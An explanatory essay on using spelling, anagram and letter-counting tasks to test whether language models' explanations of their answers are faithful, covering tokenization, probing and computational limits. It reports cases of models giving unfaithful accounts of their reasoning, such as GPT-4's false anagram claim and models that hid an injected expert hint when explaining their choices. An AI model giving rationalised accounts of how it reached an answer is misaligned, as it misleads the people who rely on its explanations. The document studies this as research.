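# Using Anagrams, Spelling and Letter Counting to Catch Unfaithful AI Explanations

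## Tokens, letters and what makes an explanation faithful

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It produces explanations the same way. When asked how it solved a puzzle, a model will usually give a fluent account of the steps, but those steps may not have taken place. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it correctly describes what produced the answer. Faithfulness is hard to check because the answer comes from arithmetic on billions of numbers, and nobody can tell how the model reached it just by reading them.

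Explanations might be easier to check on letter tasks, such as spelling a word, counting the r's in it or solving an anagram. Anyone can look up a word's spelling, and most language models receive text as chunks of several letters rather than as individual letters. An outsider can therefore compare a claim like "I rearranged the letters" with both the letters and what the model could compute.

Take a small case. The web page *Teaching & AI* reproduces some cryptic crossword clues that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. (A cryptic clue joins a definition of the answer to wordplay that builds the answer from letters.) One of them reads "Astronomical body's top hat?" and asks for six letters. The model gave the answer as "Comet" and added that this is an anagram of "top hat". It isn't. "Top hat" contains no c, no m and no e, and "comet" has five letters. (Six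 is the right count for "top hat", for whatever that is worth.)

This shows less than one might hope about how the model arrived at "Comet". No correct rearrangement of "top hat" gives "comet", so a correct rearrangement did not produce the answer. But the model may have tried to rearrange the letters and made a mistake. Or "astronomical body" may have brought up "comet" with no letters involved, and the model may have added "anagram of" because phrases like that often follow an answer in writing about cryptic crosswords. The second explanation seems much more likely, but the printed words fit both.

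A correct answer can also come with a faulty explanation. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo reason step by step through cryptic clues, and three of them then checked the reasoning for errors. One clue was "Initially, any region extending around land". The answer is AREA, from the first letters of "any region extending around". The model listed the words Any, Region, Extending and Land, and gave their initials as A, R, E and A. But those words' initials spell AREL, so the model did not get AREA by taking them. Perhaps the definition had already suggested AREA and the model wrote the letters to match. Or perhaps it took the initials correctly from the clue and made a mistake only in copying out the words, in which case its explanation is nearly right.

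### From letters to tokens

A neural network works on numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. Giving every word its own number fails because people keep inventing words, while numbering individual letters makes the sequence very long. Most current models use a compromise called byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from a 1994 compression algorithm. The paper addressed translation, where the networks of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could do little with a word outside them.

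The procedure first splits every word in a body of text into single characters and adds a mark at the end of each word. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, joins the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it appears, and repeats this for a number of merges that the designer chooses. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. With a dot as the end mark, the pair "r" and "·" occurs twice, in "newer" and "wider", and the procedure joins it into "r·". (Some other pairs also occur twice, so it could have started with one of those.) Next it joins "l" and "o" into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low", then "e" and "r·" into "er·". Applying the same merges in the same order to "lower", which was not among the four words, leaves two pieces, "low" and "er·".

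That split happens to look sensible to a human reader, but the procedure is based on frequency and uses no dictionary or syllable rules. The resulting pieces are *tokens*, the units of text that a model takes as input. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that a typical vocabulary now holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most are complete words, and roughly 30 to 40 percent are parts of words.

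The standard example is "strawberry". The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, cuts the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" and replaces these with the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Each number only marks a position in a list, where the network looks up a vector, a row of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The network computes with these vectors, so it receives three vectors where a human reader would see ten letters. A person can find one r in "str" and two in "berry", but nothing about the number 15717 indicates two r's.

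A model doesn't receive a token's individual letters as input, but it may still have learned about the token's spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) describes a token as a symbol with no internal structure, but reports that token vectors absorb a fair amount of spelling during training.

Different tokenizers can split the same word differently. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the usual pieces of "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", but in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the word with a space in front of it is a single token. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five. Any argument about what a model could have done with a word's letters therefore has to start from that model's own tokenizer.

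There is also an easy way round the whole problem. Put spaces between the letters, as in "s t r a w b e r r y", and each letter becomes a token of its own. The blogger tried this on ChatGPT and got the correct count of three, while mentioning mixed success with the trick in the past. A model can do the same for itself by *spelling out* the word before it counts, since the letters it has written are then part of the text it reads. (The plain strawberry question no longer catches the best models. By November 2025 they answered it correctly, though *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows slight variations still tripping them.)

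### Reasoning before the answer, explaining after it

Whether a model wrote the letters down before or after it answered matters a great deal because of how it generates text. The vectors for all the tokens so far go through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens around it. After the last layer, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This whole process is one *forward pass*. The system then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A one-token answer therefore takes one pass, while a paragraph of reasoning takes one pass for every token in it.

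A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, while a *post-hoc explanation* is one it writes afterwards. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the difference in terms of probabilities. Call the question x and the answer y. With a chain of thought, the model first draws some reasoning r from p(r | x), the distribution of texts that might follow the question, and then draws the answer from p(y | x, r), so the answer can depend on the reasoning. With a post-hoc explanation, the model draws the answer from p(y | x) and then draws an explanation z from p(z | x, y). Because z comes after the answer, it cannot have helped to produce it and can at best accurately report how the model did so.

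GPT-4's remark about "top hat" is post-hoc because it came after "Comet". The initials A, R, E and A came before the final answer, so they are part of a chain of thought and could have been how the model reached that answer. But they might not have been, since a model may be almost committed to an answer before it writes any reasoning, and Sun warns that a coherent chain can still be a rationalisation.

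The worry is sharper with post-hoc explanations. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a separate computation, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses what drove the answer. The model could produce a plausible explanation from the question and answer alone. To test this, he added a sentence before each multiple-choice question saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points across three small open models. He then asked the models why they had chosen it. At most 1.8 percent of the explanations gave the expert's opinion as the reason in three of the four models he questioned, and 6.4 percent did in the fourth.

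So the explanations nearly always left out a large cause of the answer. Eftekharizadeh notes that we can't tell from a transcript whether the computation that produced the explanation didn't use the expert's sentence or used it without mentioning it. Either way, an explanation that leaves out the main reason is a bad one for someone who wants to know why the model chose option C.

### Plausible, sound and faithful

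Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that are easy to confuse. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the model's real reasoning process. In their example, a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with no explanation than with a persuasive one that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

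Letter tasks also call for a notion of soundness. Saha and colleagues count a response as sound when it contains no logical or factual errors. An explanation is therefore *sound* when its stated steps are true and lead to the answer, whether or not the model used them. A reader can check this by hand. Plausibility is a looser standard, since a hurried reader may accept that the initials of Any, Region, Extending and Land spell AREA, when they actually spell AREL.

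An explanation can be sound but unfaithful, or faithful but unsound. *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* (Rozner, Potts and Mahowald, 2021) includes the clue "Confused, Bret makes a language model (4)". The answer is BERT, a well-known language model whose name is an anagram of "Bret". A model might get BERT from only the words "a language model" and the length, then write that it rearranged the letters of "Bret". This explanation would be sound, because the letters match and the wordplay does give the answer, but unfaithful, because the model didn't find the answer that way.

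For the reverse, suppose a model counts the r's in "strawberry" by spelling it out, but writes s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-y, counts two r's, and answers "two". The explanation is unsound because the spelling is wrong, but it may well be faithful if the misspelling led to the wrong answer. We can test this by restoring the missing r and letting the model continue from there. If the answer changes to three, it depended on the letters the model wrote.

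*State Stream Transformer (SST)* includes a real transcript in which a model spells S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, remarks that it sees one R, and concludes that there are two. "Two" follows from neither the spelling nor the remark, so it probably came from somewhere else. The paper suggests a habitual response to a familiar question. This mismatch between steps and answer seems better evidence of unfaithfulness than a false step would be, since the false step in the misspelled example leads directly to the answer.

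### Criteria that disagree

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with indirect tests, which do not always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for some common criteria, two of which apply to explanations that pick out the important words of an input. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's probability for its answer when it gets only those words, and a small drop counts in the explanation's favour. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when only those words are deleted, and a large drop counts in the explanation's favour.

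Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations, as some invented numbers for the BERT clue show. Suppose the model gives BERT a probability of 0.9 on the full clue. One explanation picks out "a language model". With only those words the probability is 0.7, and without them it is 0.8, because the anagram still points to the answer. A rival explanation picks out just the "(4)". With only that, the probability is zero, and without it the probability is 0.5, because longer names now compete. Sufficiency favours "a language model", since keeping only those words lowers the probability by 0.2, against 0.9 for the "(4)". Comprehensiveness favours the "(4)", since removing it lowers the probability by 0.4, against 0.1 for "a language model". Both calculations are correct, but they test different properties of an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea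 of faithfulness doesn't settle which criterion to use, so whoever picks one has to defend it for the particular use.

Tests of written reasoning have the same difficulty. Some edit the chain of thought, while others train the model to forget what a given step contains, and both then check whether the answer changes. Sun tuned models to do better on one such measure and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to the others, which suggests that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that no method will meet a standard of perfect faithfulness.

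A simple dictionary check is attractive for these reasons, but it judges an explanation by the correct answer, which Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against. A wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one, and a test based on correct answers rewards explanations for matching what people think the model should have done. An explanation that gets the spelling of "strawberry" wrong is unsound, but calling it unfaithful requires a further premise about the model.

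A false claim about letters shows that an explanation is unfaithful only if the model did not act on the falsehood. If GPT-4 had somehow processed "top hat" as if it contained a c, an m and an e, and had built "comet" out of them, its explanation would be wrong about the word but faithful. An impossible claim describes work that the model could not have done, such as going through a word letter by letter in a single forward pass that never received the letters. An explanation like that would be unfaithful even if every letter in it were correct. But this applies only if the model really could not have done the work, and a model whose vectors carry some spelling, and which can write a word out before it counts, can do more with letters than its input suggests.

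## Which computations tokenization rules out

A common argument against explanations of letter tasks has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The letters of the word are not in the model's input.
2. According to the explanation, the model inspected those letters.
3. Therefore the explanation is false.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the model might have inspected a spelling it learned in training. The argument also needs the premise that a model can inspect only letters in its input. That premise is the weakest part of the argument, but the two stated premises also have problems.

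The first premise usually holds for common words in ordinary text. It fails when someone types "s t r a w b e r r y", and it can partly fail for rare strings, which tokenizers often split into very short pieces, some of them single letters. Even where the premise holds, the letters may be recoverable. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) distinguishes whether an input preserves information from whether a model can access it. GPT-4's three numbers for "strawberry" determine all ten letters, and anyone with the vocabulary list can turn them back into text. The list is not part of the input, so the model can recover the letters only if training has stored something equivalent in its parameters.

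Whether the second premise holds depends on the explanation's wording. "I went through the word letter by letter and found three r's" clearly describes an inspection. "There is one r in 'str' and two in 'berry'" states two facts without describing how the model reached them. "I counted the r's" could be read either way. A critic has to choose a reading first, and the most literal one is the easiest to refute but not necessarily the fairest.

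As for the missing premise, people who rely on it may have any of three claims in mind:

- The model has no information about the letters.
- The model has the information but cannot use it for this task in one forward pass.
- The model has the information and uses it by another route, such as recalling the answer.

If a model has no information about the letters, it cannot have inspected them. If it has the information but one pass is too short for the task, an immediate answer cannot have come from inspecting them either. If the model recalled the answer, it did not count on this occasion, though it might have been able to. An explanation that describes counting would still be false, but showing this requires evidence about what the model actually did, which the tokenizer does not provide.

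### Three ways to count the r's in "strawberry"

Take GPT-4's split into "str", "aw" and "berry". Boman proves the fairly obvious fact that a letter occurs in a word as often as it occurs in all the word's tokens together. Writing #r for the number of r's,

#r(strawberry) = #r(str) + #r(aw) + #r(berry) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token and add up the relevant counts. With 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, that is 2.6 million counts, few compared with billions of parameters. Such a model would count letters exactly without any letter having its own position in the computation.

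The model could also recall the total for the whole word, especially now that the answer to the strawberry question is widely published online. For GPT-4o, which receives " strawberry" as a single token, adding up the token counts is the same as recalling the total.

A model could also guess the count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". It took the most probable next token as the answer, so every answer came from one forward pass. The right answers were 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, and the models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers about evenly. After instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant,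 most models alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40 percent. Probes could still read the right count from the models' internal vectors much of the time. Always answering "1" would do rather well on everyday words, where a letter that occurs at all usually occurs once, even though it does badly on a balanced test.

A model can also use clues to guess a letter count. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a counting test in which the letter in the question alone predicted the count with an accuracy of 0.46, because about half the items with a count of three asked about e. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted the count with an accuracy of 0.59. A model that had learned only that e is common and that long words repeat letters would therefore often guess correctly.

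Each route makes a different explanation true:

| How the model got "three" | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It recalled 1, 0 and 2 and added them | "One r in 'str' and two in 'berry' make three." | "I checked each of the ten letters in turn." |
| It recalled the total for the word | "I remembered that 'strawberry' has three r's." | "I added up the r's in the parts of the word." |
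| It guessed a likely count | "Three seemed likely for a word like this." | "I worked it out from the spelling." |

A dictionary can't show which route the model took. The explanation "One r in 'str' and two in 'berry' make three" is correct whichever route it was, but faithful only if the model added token counts. The model may instead reconstruct the spelling in early layers and count the letters in later ones, all within one pass. "I counted the letters" would then be roughly true, and the tokenized input doesn't rule this out.

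The routes should produce different mistakes. If a model adds token counts and has the wrong count for "berry", it should make the same mistake in other words that contain that token. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) calls this kind of knowledge about tokens "token awareness". In its example, a model that doesn't know how many r's are in "str" gets "strawberry" wrong, however well it adds. A model that recalls whole-word totals should instead do well on dictionary words and badly on invented ones, even those made of familiar tokens.

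Saha and colleagues ran a similar test, asking models for the number of letters in a string. They compared words from the models' vocabularies with gibberish of the same lengths, made by replacing every letter with a random one. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.0 percent on the words and 62.1 percent on the gibberish, and Llama 3 70B scored 99.6 and 87.5. They suspect that models learn lengths from texts that state them, such as lists of words sorted by length, but they don't consider the result conclusive. A model that added up token lengths would also do worse on gibberish, because gibberish breaks into more tokens. GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 99.8 to 98.8, so recalling the lengths of whole words can explain very little of its performance.

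### Whether models can "see" characters

People on internet forums who claim that models have no information about letters usually say that models "cannot see" characters. One much-discussed post pointed out that GPT-4o receives " strawberry" as token 101830, and concluded that the model could give the correct number of r's only if it had memorised that this token contains three.

Commenters replied that someone who hears the word "strawberry" can't see its letters either, but can spell it and count them. Even old and small models can do the same if a user tells them to write the word out first. Others doubted that a model needs to be trained on a statement about the r's in "strawberry" to count them. Training text contains the word in capitals, with typos and in computer code that splits strings, and each of these forms has different tokens. A model that learns to treat them as versions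 of one word also learns a good deal about its letters.

The author accepted much of this and retreated to the weaker claim that a model can memorise various things that lead to the right answer, but cannot count the characters in its input. That is true of a word that arrives as one token, but it only repeats the argument's first premise and doesn't address letters the model has stored.

The author's best evidence was "riedenheit", a fragment of the German word "Zufriedenheit" (contentment) that is a single GPT-4o token. The author reported that ChatGPT could not spell it, and when a commenter tried, ChatGPT at first spelled "Zufriedenheit" instead. Someone objected that ChatGPT seemed to be treating the fragment as a misspelling of another word, and the author later found a prompt that produced the correct spelling. ChatGPT still could not reverse the fragment. The author theorized that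 this was because training text contains many words spelled forwards and few spelled backwards. If so, a model can have access to a word's letters for one task but not for another, and a failure to reverse a word is weak evidence about whether the model knows how to spell it.

### Why letter knowledge comes late

The forum argument does get something right, which is that models have to learn spelling from rather poor evidence. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, describe this as a problem of low mutual information. The mutual information between two things measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. For the text X around a word and the word's letters C, it is

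I(X; C) = E[ log ( p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ],

where E stands for an average over the text. It is zero when the two are independent. A word's identity fixes its letters, so the mutual information between word and letters is high. But people rarely mention the letters of the words they write, because any reader can see them, and Cosma and colleagues conclude that the mutual information between context and letters is close to zero for a model trained on tokens.

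The context around a word does carry information about its spelling. A sentence about cream and summer fruit makes "strawberry" more likely, and so makes its letters more likely too. If every word has exactly one spelling, the context carries as much information about the spelling as about the word. The obstacle to learning spelling is that a model often encounters a token's number in training but seldom encounters text that connects the number with letters.

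To watch models learn the connection, Cosma and colleagues created 19 tasks, 7 on whole words and 12 on characters. A word task might be to remove "red" from "Strawberries are red and sweet", and a character task to remove every r, which gives "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet". None of the tasks involved counting. The training sentences used words of 4, 6 or 8 random letters, each a single token, so a model could not rely on knowledge of English.

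Accuracy on the character tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. Larger vocabularies and longer words delayed the rise. With 8,192 four-letter words, the rise came after 180,000 training steps for a model with 45 million parameters and after 81,000 for one with 150 million. A model with 10 million parameters still had not shown it after 750,000 steps. Doubling the vocabulary delayed the rise to 260,000 steps for the 45-million-parameter model and 110,000 for the 150-million-parameter model.

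Cosma and colleagues explain the suddenness with percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join up into a connected whole. The tokens and letters can be pictured as two columns, with a line for every connection the model has learned. At first the lines form small, separate groups. Past a critical number of lines, most of the groups join, and the model begins to generalise. On this theory the delay should grow with the square root of |V| × K, where |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary and K the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should then multiply the delay by √2, or about 1.41. The ratios from the figures above are 1.44 and 1.36, a good match for so few data points.

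So a model may well have no information about letters if it is small or has not trained for long, while a larger model with the same tokenizer has plenty, and nobody can tell from the tokenizer alone that a model lacks this information. The experiment can't show how much any commercial model has, since its largest network had 150 million parameters and most of the training text was artificial. On Wikipedia sentences with two real tokenizers, the basic model never learned the character tasks. Direct access to the letters helps a great deal. A small extra module that supplied them let the 10-million-parameter model learn the tasks by step 77,000. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, a model with letter information in its token vectors answered "3" to the strawberry question, where an otherwise similar model answered "2".

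### What fits into one forward pass

Even if a model knows the letters, a single pass might be too short to count them. Zhang and colleagues argue that counting is naturally step-by-step, since you must get to two before you can get to three. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes all positions in parallel and sends results forward only from layer to layer, so the number of successive steps in a pass is fixed.

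Counting can be done in parallel. Ten people can add up ten numbers in four rounds by working in pairs, and in general n numbers take about log₂ n rounds. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer transformer can count exactly if its vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens, because each token can then have its own direction. The layer averages the vectors of the whole sequence, which gives a histogram with one bar per token, and a small network then reads off the bar for the token being counted. In the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the bar for "a" represents a count of four.

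When m exceeds d, the vectors must share directions, so the bars interfere with each other. If m is at least 2d, the histogram method's error on some sequences grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence's length. Another method still works, in which the last token attends only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each gets 1/c of the attention, and the network has to turn 1/c back into c. Doing this precisely requires a component whose width grows with the sequence's length, so a model of fixed size fails once sequences are long enough.

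None of this prevents a model from counting the letters in "strawberry". A real model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its vectors, but the alphabet has only 26 letters, so a model could give each one nearly its own direction. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4 has enough layers to count up to ten internally, and attribute its mistakes to tokenization. They also accept that hand-set weights could make a transformer count in parallel, but say ordinary training doesn't find such weights. Yehudai and colleagues had four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters count whole tokens and answer immediately. Errors grew as the sequences got longer, though much more slowly for Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training was heavy on code, mathematics or synthetic logic. The practical limit seems to depend at least as much on what a model has learned as on its architecture.

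There are also general bounds on what transformers can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a constant number of steps. Counting is in that class, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates limits for specific models. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without writing anything readable in between. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds are 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest, at the longest input the models accept. The trained models may do much less, but adding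 up ten numbers has a depth of only four, so these bounds don't rule out counting the r's in "strawberry".

Some explanations do exceed the bound. The letters of "strawberry" have 10!/3! = 604,800 different orders. If the largest Gemma 3 model solved an anagram of the word in one pass and then explained that it had tried the orders one after another until it found the right one, the explanation could easily describe more successive steps than the pass contains. The model might still have used the letters. A computer program can solve anagrams without trying any orders, by sorting the letters alphabetically and looking up the result, and a network could do something similar by matching a histogram of letters against stored words. A large enough lookup table gives the answer to any problem in very few steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues make an exception for lookup tables in their definition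 and limit their bound to circuits of reasonable size. A table of common words is small, so a single pass can handle those words easily.

The limits also depend on the model's design. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the depth of a standard transformer is proportional to its number of layers if we count written tokens as readable and internal vectors as unreadable. A design that fed its internal vectors back into itself could run much longer chains of computation without writing anything down.

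Long anagrams and invented words are harder for more ordinary reasons. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 models on unscrambling words. Both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions did worse as words got longer, and struggled with words of 12 to 18 letters. Unusual letter combinations were also difficult. A scrambled word breaks into tokens unrelated to the answer's tokens, so the model has to combine the letters of several unfamiliar pieces. If it knows the letters of each piece with a probability of 0.9, and the pieces are independent, it has all the letters of a one-token word 90 percent of the time, but all the letters of a five-token string only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the time. It also can't rely on a memorized letter count for an invented word.

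### Writing the letters down

If a model spells the word out before answering, the first premise of the argument is false. Boman stresses that later passes work on the tokens, not the characters shown on screen. Writing s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y therefore helps, but repeating "strawberry" as a whole word would not.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with random strings of a's and b's. They typed some strings normally, so that the tokenizer merged neighbouring letters, and put punctuation between the letters of others to give each letter its own token. The model either answered at once or counted in writing first. The percentages of correct counts for the letter a were:

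| | Merged letters | Separate letters |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 30.1 | 50.7 |
| 10–20 letters, written counting | 45.7 | 96.8 |
| 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 30–40 letters, written counting | 2.0 | 56.1 |

Separating the letters helped little by itself on the longer strings, and written counting by itself gave slightly worse results than using neither method, so the model needed both. This is the best evidence here that a model can have the letters in its input and still be unable to count them in one pass, at least for this model and for strings much longer than most words.

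To spell a word out, the model must still recall its letters. Once it has written them, "I spelled the word and counted the r's" can be a faithful explanation. The transcript shows that the model spelled the word, but not that the count came from the spelling. One of the forum commenters had GPT-3.5 Turbo write "strawberry" one letter per line with a running tally of r's. It left the first r without a number, put "1st R" next to the a, numbered the last two r's second and third, and gave the correct total of three. Perhaps the tally was one line late, or perhaps the model already had the total and fitted the tally to it. Boman proposes testing this by comparing the model's answers when it is given its own working, a correct version, a slightly corrupted version and an irrelevant text of the same length.

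### A weaker argument that works

With these corrections, the argument looks like this.

1. The word reached the model in tokens of several letters, and the model did not write the letters out before it answered, even in reasoning that the user doesn't see.
2. According to the explanation, the model worked through the individual letters before it answered.
3. In tests on similar words, this model's immediate answers look more like recall or guessing than like counting.
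4. Therefore the explanation is probably false.

How probable depends on the tests. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model counted, as against recalled, once we have seen a test result:

odds after the result = odds before × p(result if it counted) / p(result if it recalled).

Suppose a tester starts with even odds that a model counts letters rather than recalling whole-word totals. The tester makes up some short words from tokens the model can spell, and the model gets most of the counts wrong. A model that counts letters should be able to handle these words, so the result might have a probability of 0.1 if the model counts and 0.6 if it recalls totals. (These numbers are invented.) The odds that the model counted fall to 1 to 6, or about 14 percent.

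Suppose the tester uses strings of forty letters instead. A model that counts would often fail on these too, so the probability of failure might be 0.5 for a model that counts and 0.6 for one that doesn't. A failure then lowers the chance that the model counted only to 45 percent. Harder letter tasks therefore aren't always better tests of an explanation. A short invented word that a counting model would get right can be more informative than a long one that a model would probably get wrong by any method.

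## What models know internally about letters

Tests with invented words examine only a model's answers. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can also record the vectors that the network computes while producing an answer and look for information about letters in them. The vectors are long rows of unlabelled numbers, so researchers usually train a second, much smaller program, called a *probe*, to read them.

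### How a probe finds letters

Suppose we want to know whether a model's vector for the token "berry" encodes that the token contains an r. We collect the vectors of several thousand tokens, label each one "r" or "no r", and train a probe to predict the label. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the vector by its own weight, adds up the results, and outputs "r" if the total is high enough. Training changes the probe's weights but not the model's. We then test the probe on tokens left out of its training.

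Without that last step, the result would mean very little. Every token has its own vector, so a large enough probe can memorise which vectors belong to tokens containing "r", even if the vectors are random. Memorisation doesn't help with new tokens, so to do well on those, the probe needs something that the vectors of tokens containing "r" have in common.

Itzhak and Levy built a demanding probe of this kind, SpellingBee, in 2021. It receives a token's *embedding*, the vector the network looks up for that token before the first layer, and must spell out the whole token. After training on 32,000 tokens, it spelled 31.8 percent of unseen tokens exactly for RoBERTa-Large and 32.9 percent for GPT2-Medium, two models of about 350 million parameters. When they replaced the embeddings with random vectors, it spelled none correctly.

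Even when the test tokens are kept out of training, a probe can benefit from having trained on similar ones. A probe trained on "dog" can easily spell "dogs", because the two tokens have similar embeddings and spellings. In a stricter version, Itzhak and Levy removed from the training set the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token, along with any token that shared its dictionary form. The scores fell to 17.7 and 16.5 percent.

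The stricter version can reverse a comparison between models. CharacterBERT builds its embeddings from letters, while RoBERTa-Base never receives any. On whole words, RoBERTa-Base scored 43.0 percent on the easier test and CharacterBERT scored 28.2 percent. With the related words removed, CharacterBERT led by 12.9 percent to 9.9 percent. CharacterBERT scored this low despite having the letters as input, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

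Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked an easier question, namely whether a token contains a given letter at all. They trained one probe per letter, with equal numbers of tokens that had the letter and tokens that didn't, and kept words with the same dictionary form on the same side of the split. They report an average F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and 48.4 for random vectors. (F1 combines the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of real cases that it finds. Guessing gives about 50 here.)

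The 93.7 figure is probably too high. The same paper gives scores of only 83 to 86 for the vowels a, e, o and u, and hardly any letter scores far enough above 93 to offset them. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, noticed that the published averages match the results for the letter z alone. They remeasured GPT-J over the whole alphabet and got an accuracy of 88.0 percent. Token length explained part of that, since a longer token is more likely to contain any given letter. When they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, accuracy fell to 84.0 percent.

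That is still far above chance, but it doesn't amount to knowing how a word is spelled. If a probe had an independent 0.84 probability of getting each of the 26 letters right, it would get all 26 right for only about 1 percent of tokens. Even a perfect score would not show the order of the letters or whether a word has one r or three.

### How letters get into the vectors

Training text rarely connects a token with its letters, so this knowledge needs explaining. One of the two explanations Kaushal and Mahowald offer is grammar. About 12 percent of English words contain a y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which words are adverbs has also learned something about which words contain y. Their probe for y was most confident about "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". Grammar can't fully explain the knowledge, though. A probe that received only grammatical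 categories scored at best 61.2, against 49.7 for random vectors.

Kaushal and Mahowald's other explanation, similar to the forum commenters', is that a model learns about letters by connecting the different tokens for one word. GPT tokenizers treat "dictionary" as one token after a space but split it into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and they split the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald tested this by training simple word vectors on text in which they randomly varied the splits. Varying 5 percent of words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but varying half lowered it to 62.3. The gain is small, and they did not repeat the experiment with a large language model.

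Sato and Sasano found that models can also learn about spelling from the tokenizer's rules for joining letters. They replaced every letter in a training corpus at random, so that no word kept a stable spelling, and trained a small model on the result. Probes still scored 58.2 percent, compared with 66.7 percent on normal text. The joining rules limit which tokens can appear next to each other. If the first rule joins b and c, a token ending in b never comes directly before a token beginning with c in the same word, because the tokenizer would already have joined the two letters. A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore learns something about their spelling. When Sato and Sasano kept the rules but shuffled the tokens to destroy these patterns, accuracy dropped to 50.1 percent.

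A model may give the right answer about the y in "selectively" because the word is an adverb. The explanation "I looked at the letters" would then poorly describe how the model got the answer, even though it does have information about the letter.

### Fetching letters one at a time

Larger models can spell out a token much more accurately than probes can recover its spelling from the embedding. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on tokens of at least five letters. Given three worked examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4 percent of the tokens correctly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.9 percent. Probes on the embeddings recovered the first letter more than 80 percent of the time in every model except Amber, and were steadily less accurate on later letters.

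To see where the other letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui trained probes on every layer. For example, when the model is spelling "token" and has written "t o", the probe is trained to predict "k" from the vector at the "o", which the model will use to produce the next letter. The probe's accuracy is moderate in the early layers and lower in the middle layers. It then rises sharply at what they call the "breakthrough" layer, a little under halfway through LLaMA3-8B, and is almost perfect by the end. In three of the four models, the same layer also gives the most attention to the original token, so the model seems to retrieve the next letter from that token at about that depth.

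The breakthrough layer is therefore where one letter becomes available, which doesn't mean the model has the full spelling at that point. High accuracy in the last layers is also less surprising than it looks, because the vector there is nearly the model's output, so a probe that finds "k" in it is detecting what the model is about to write.

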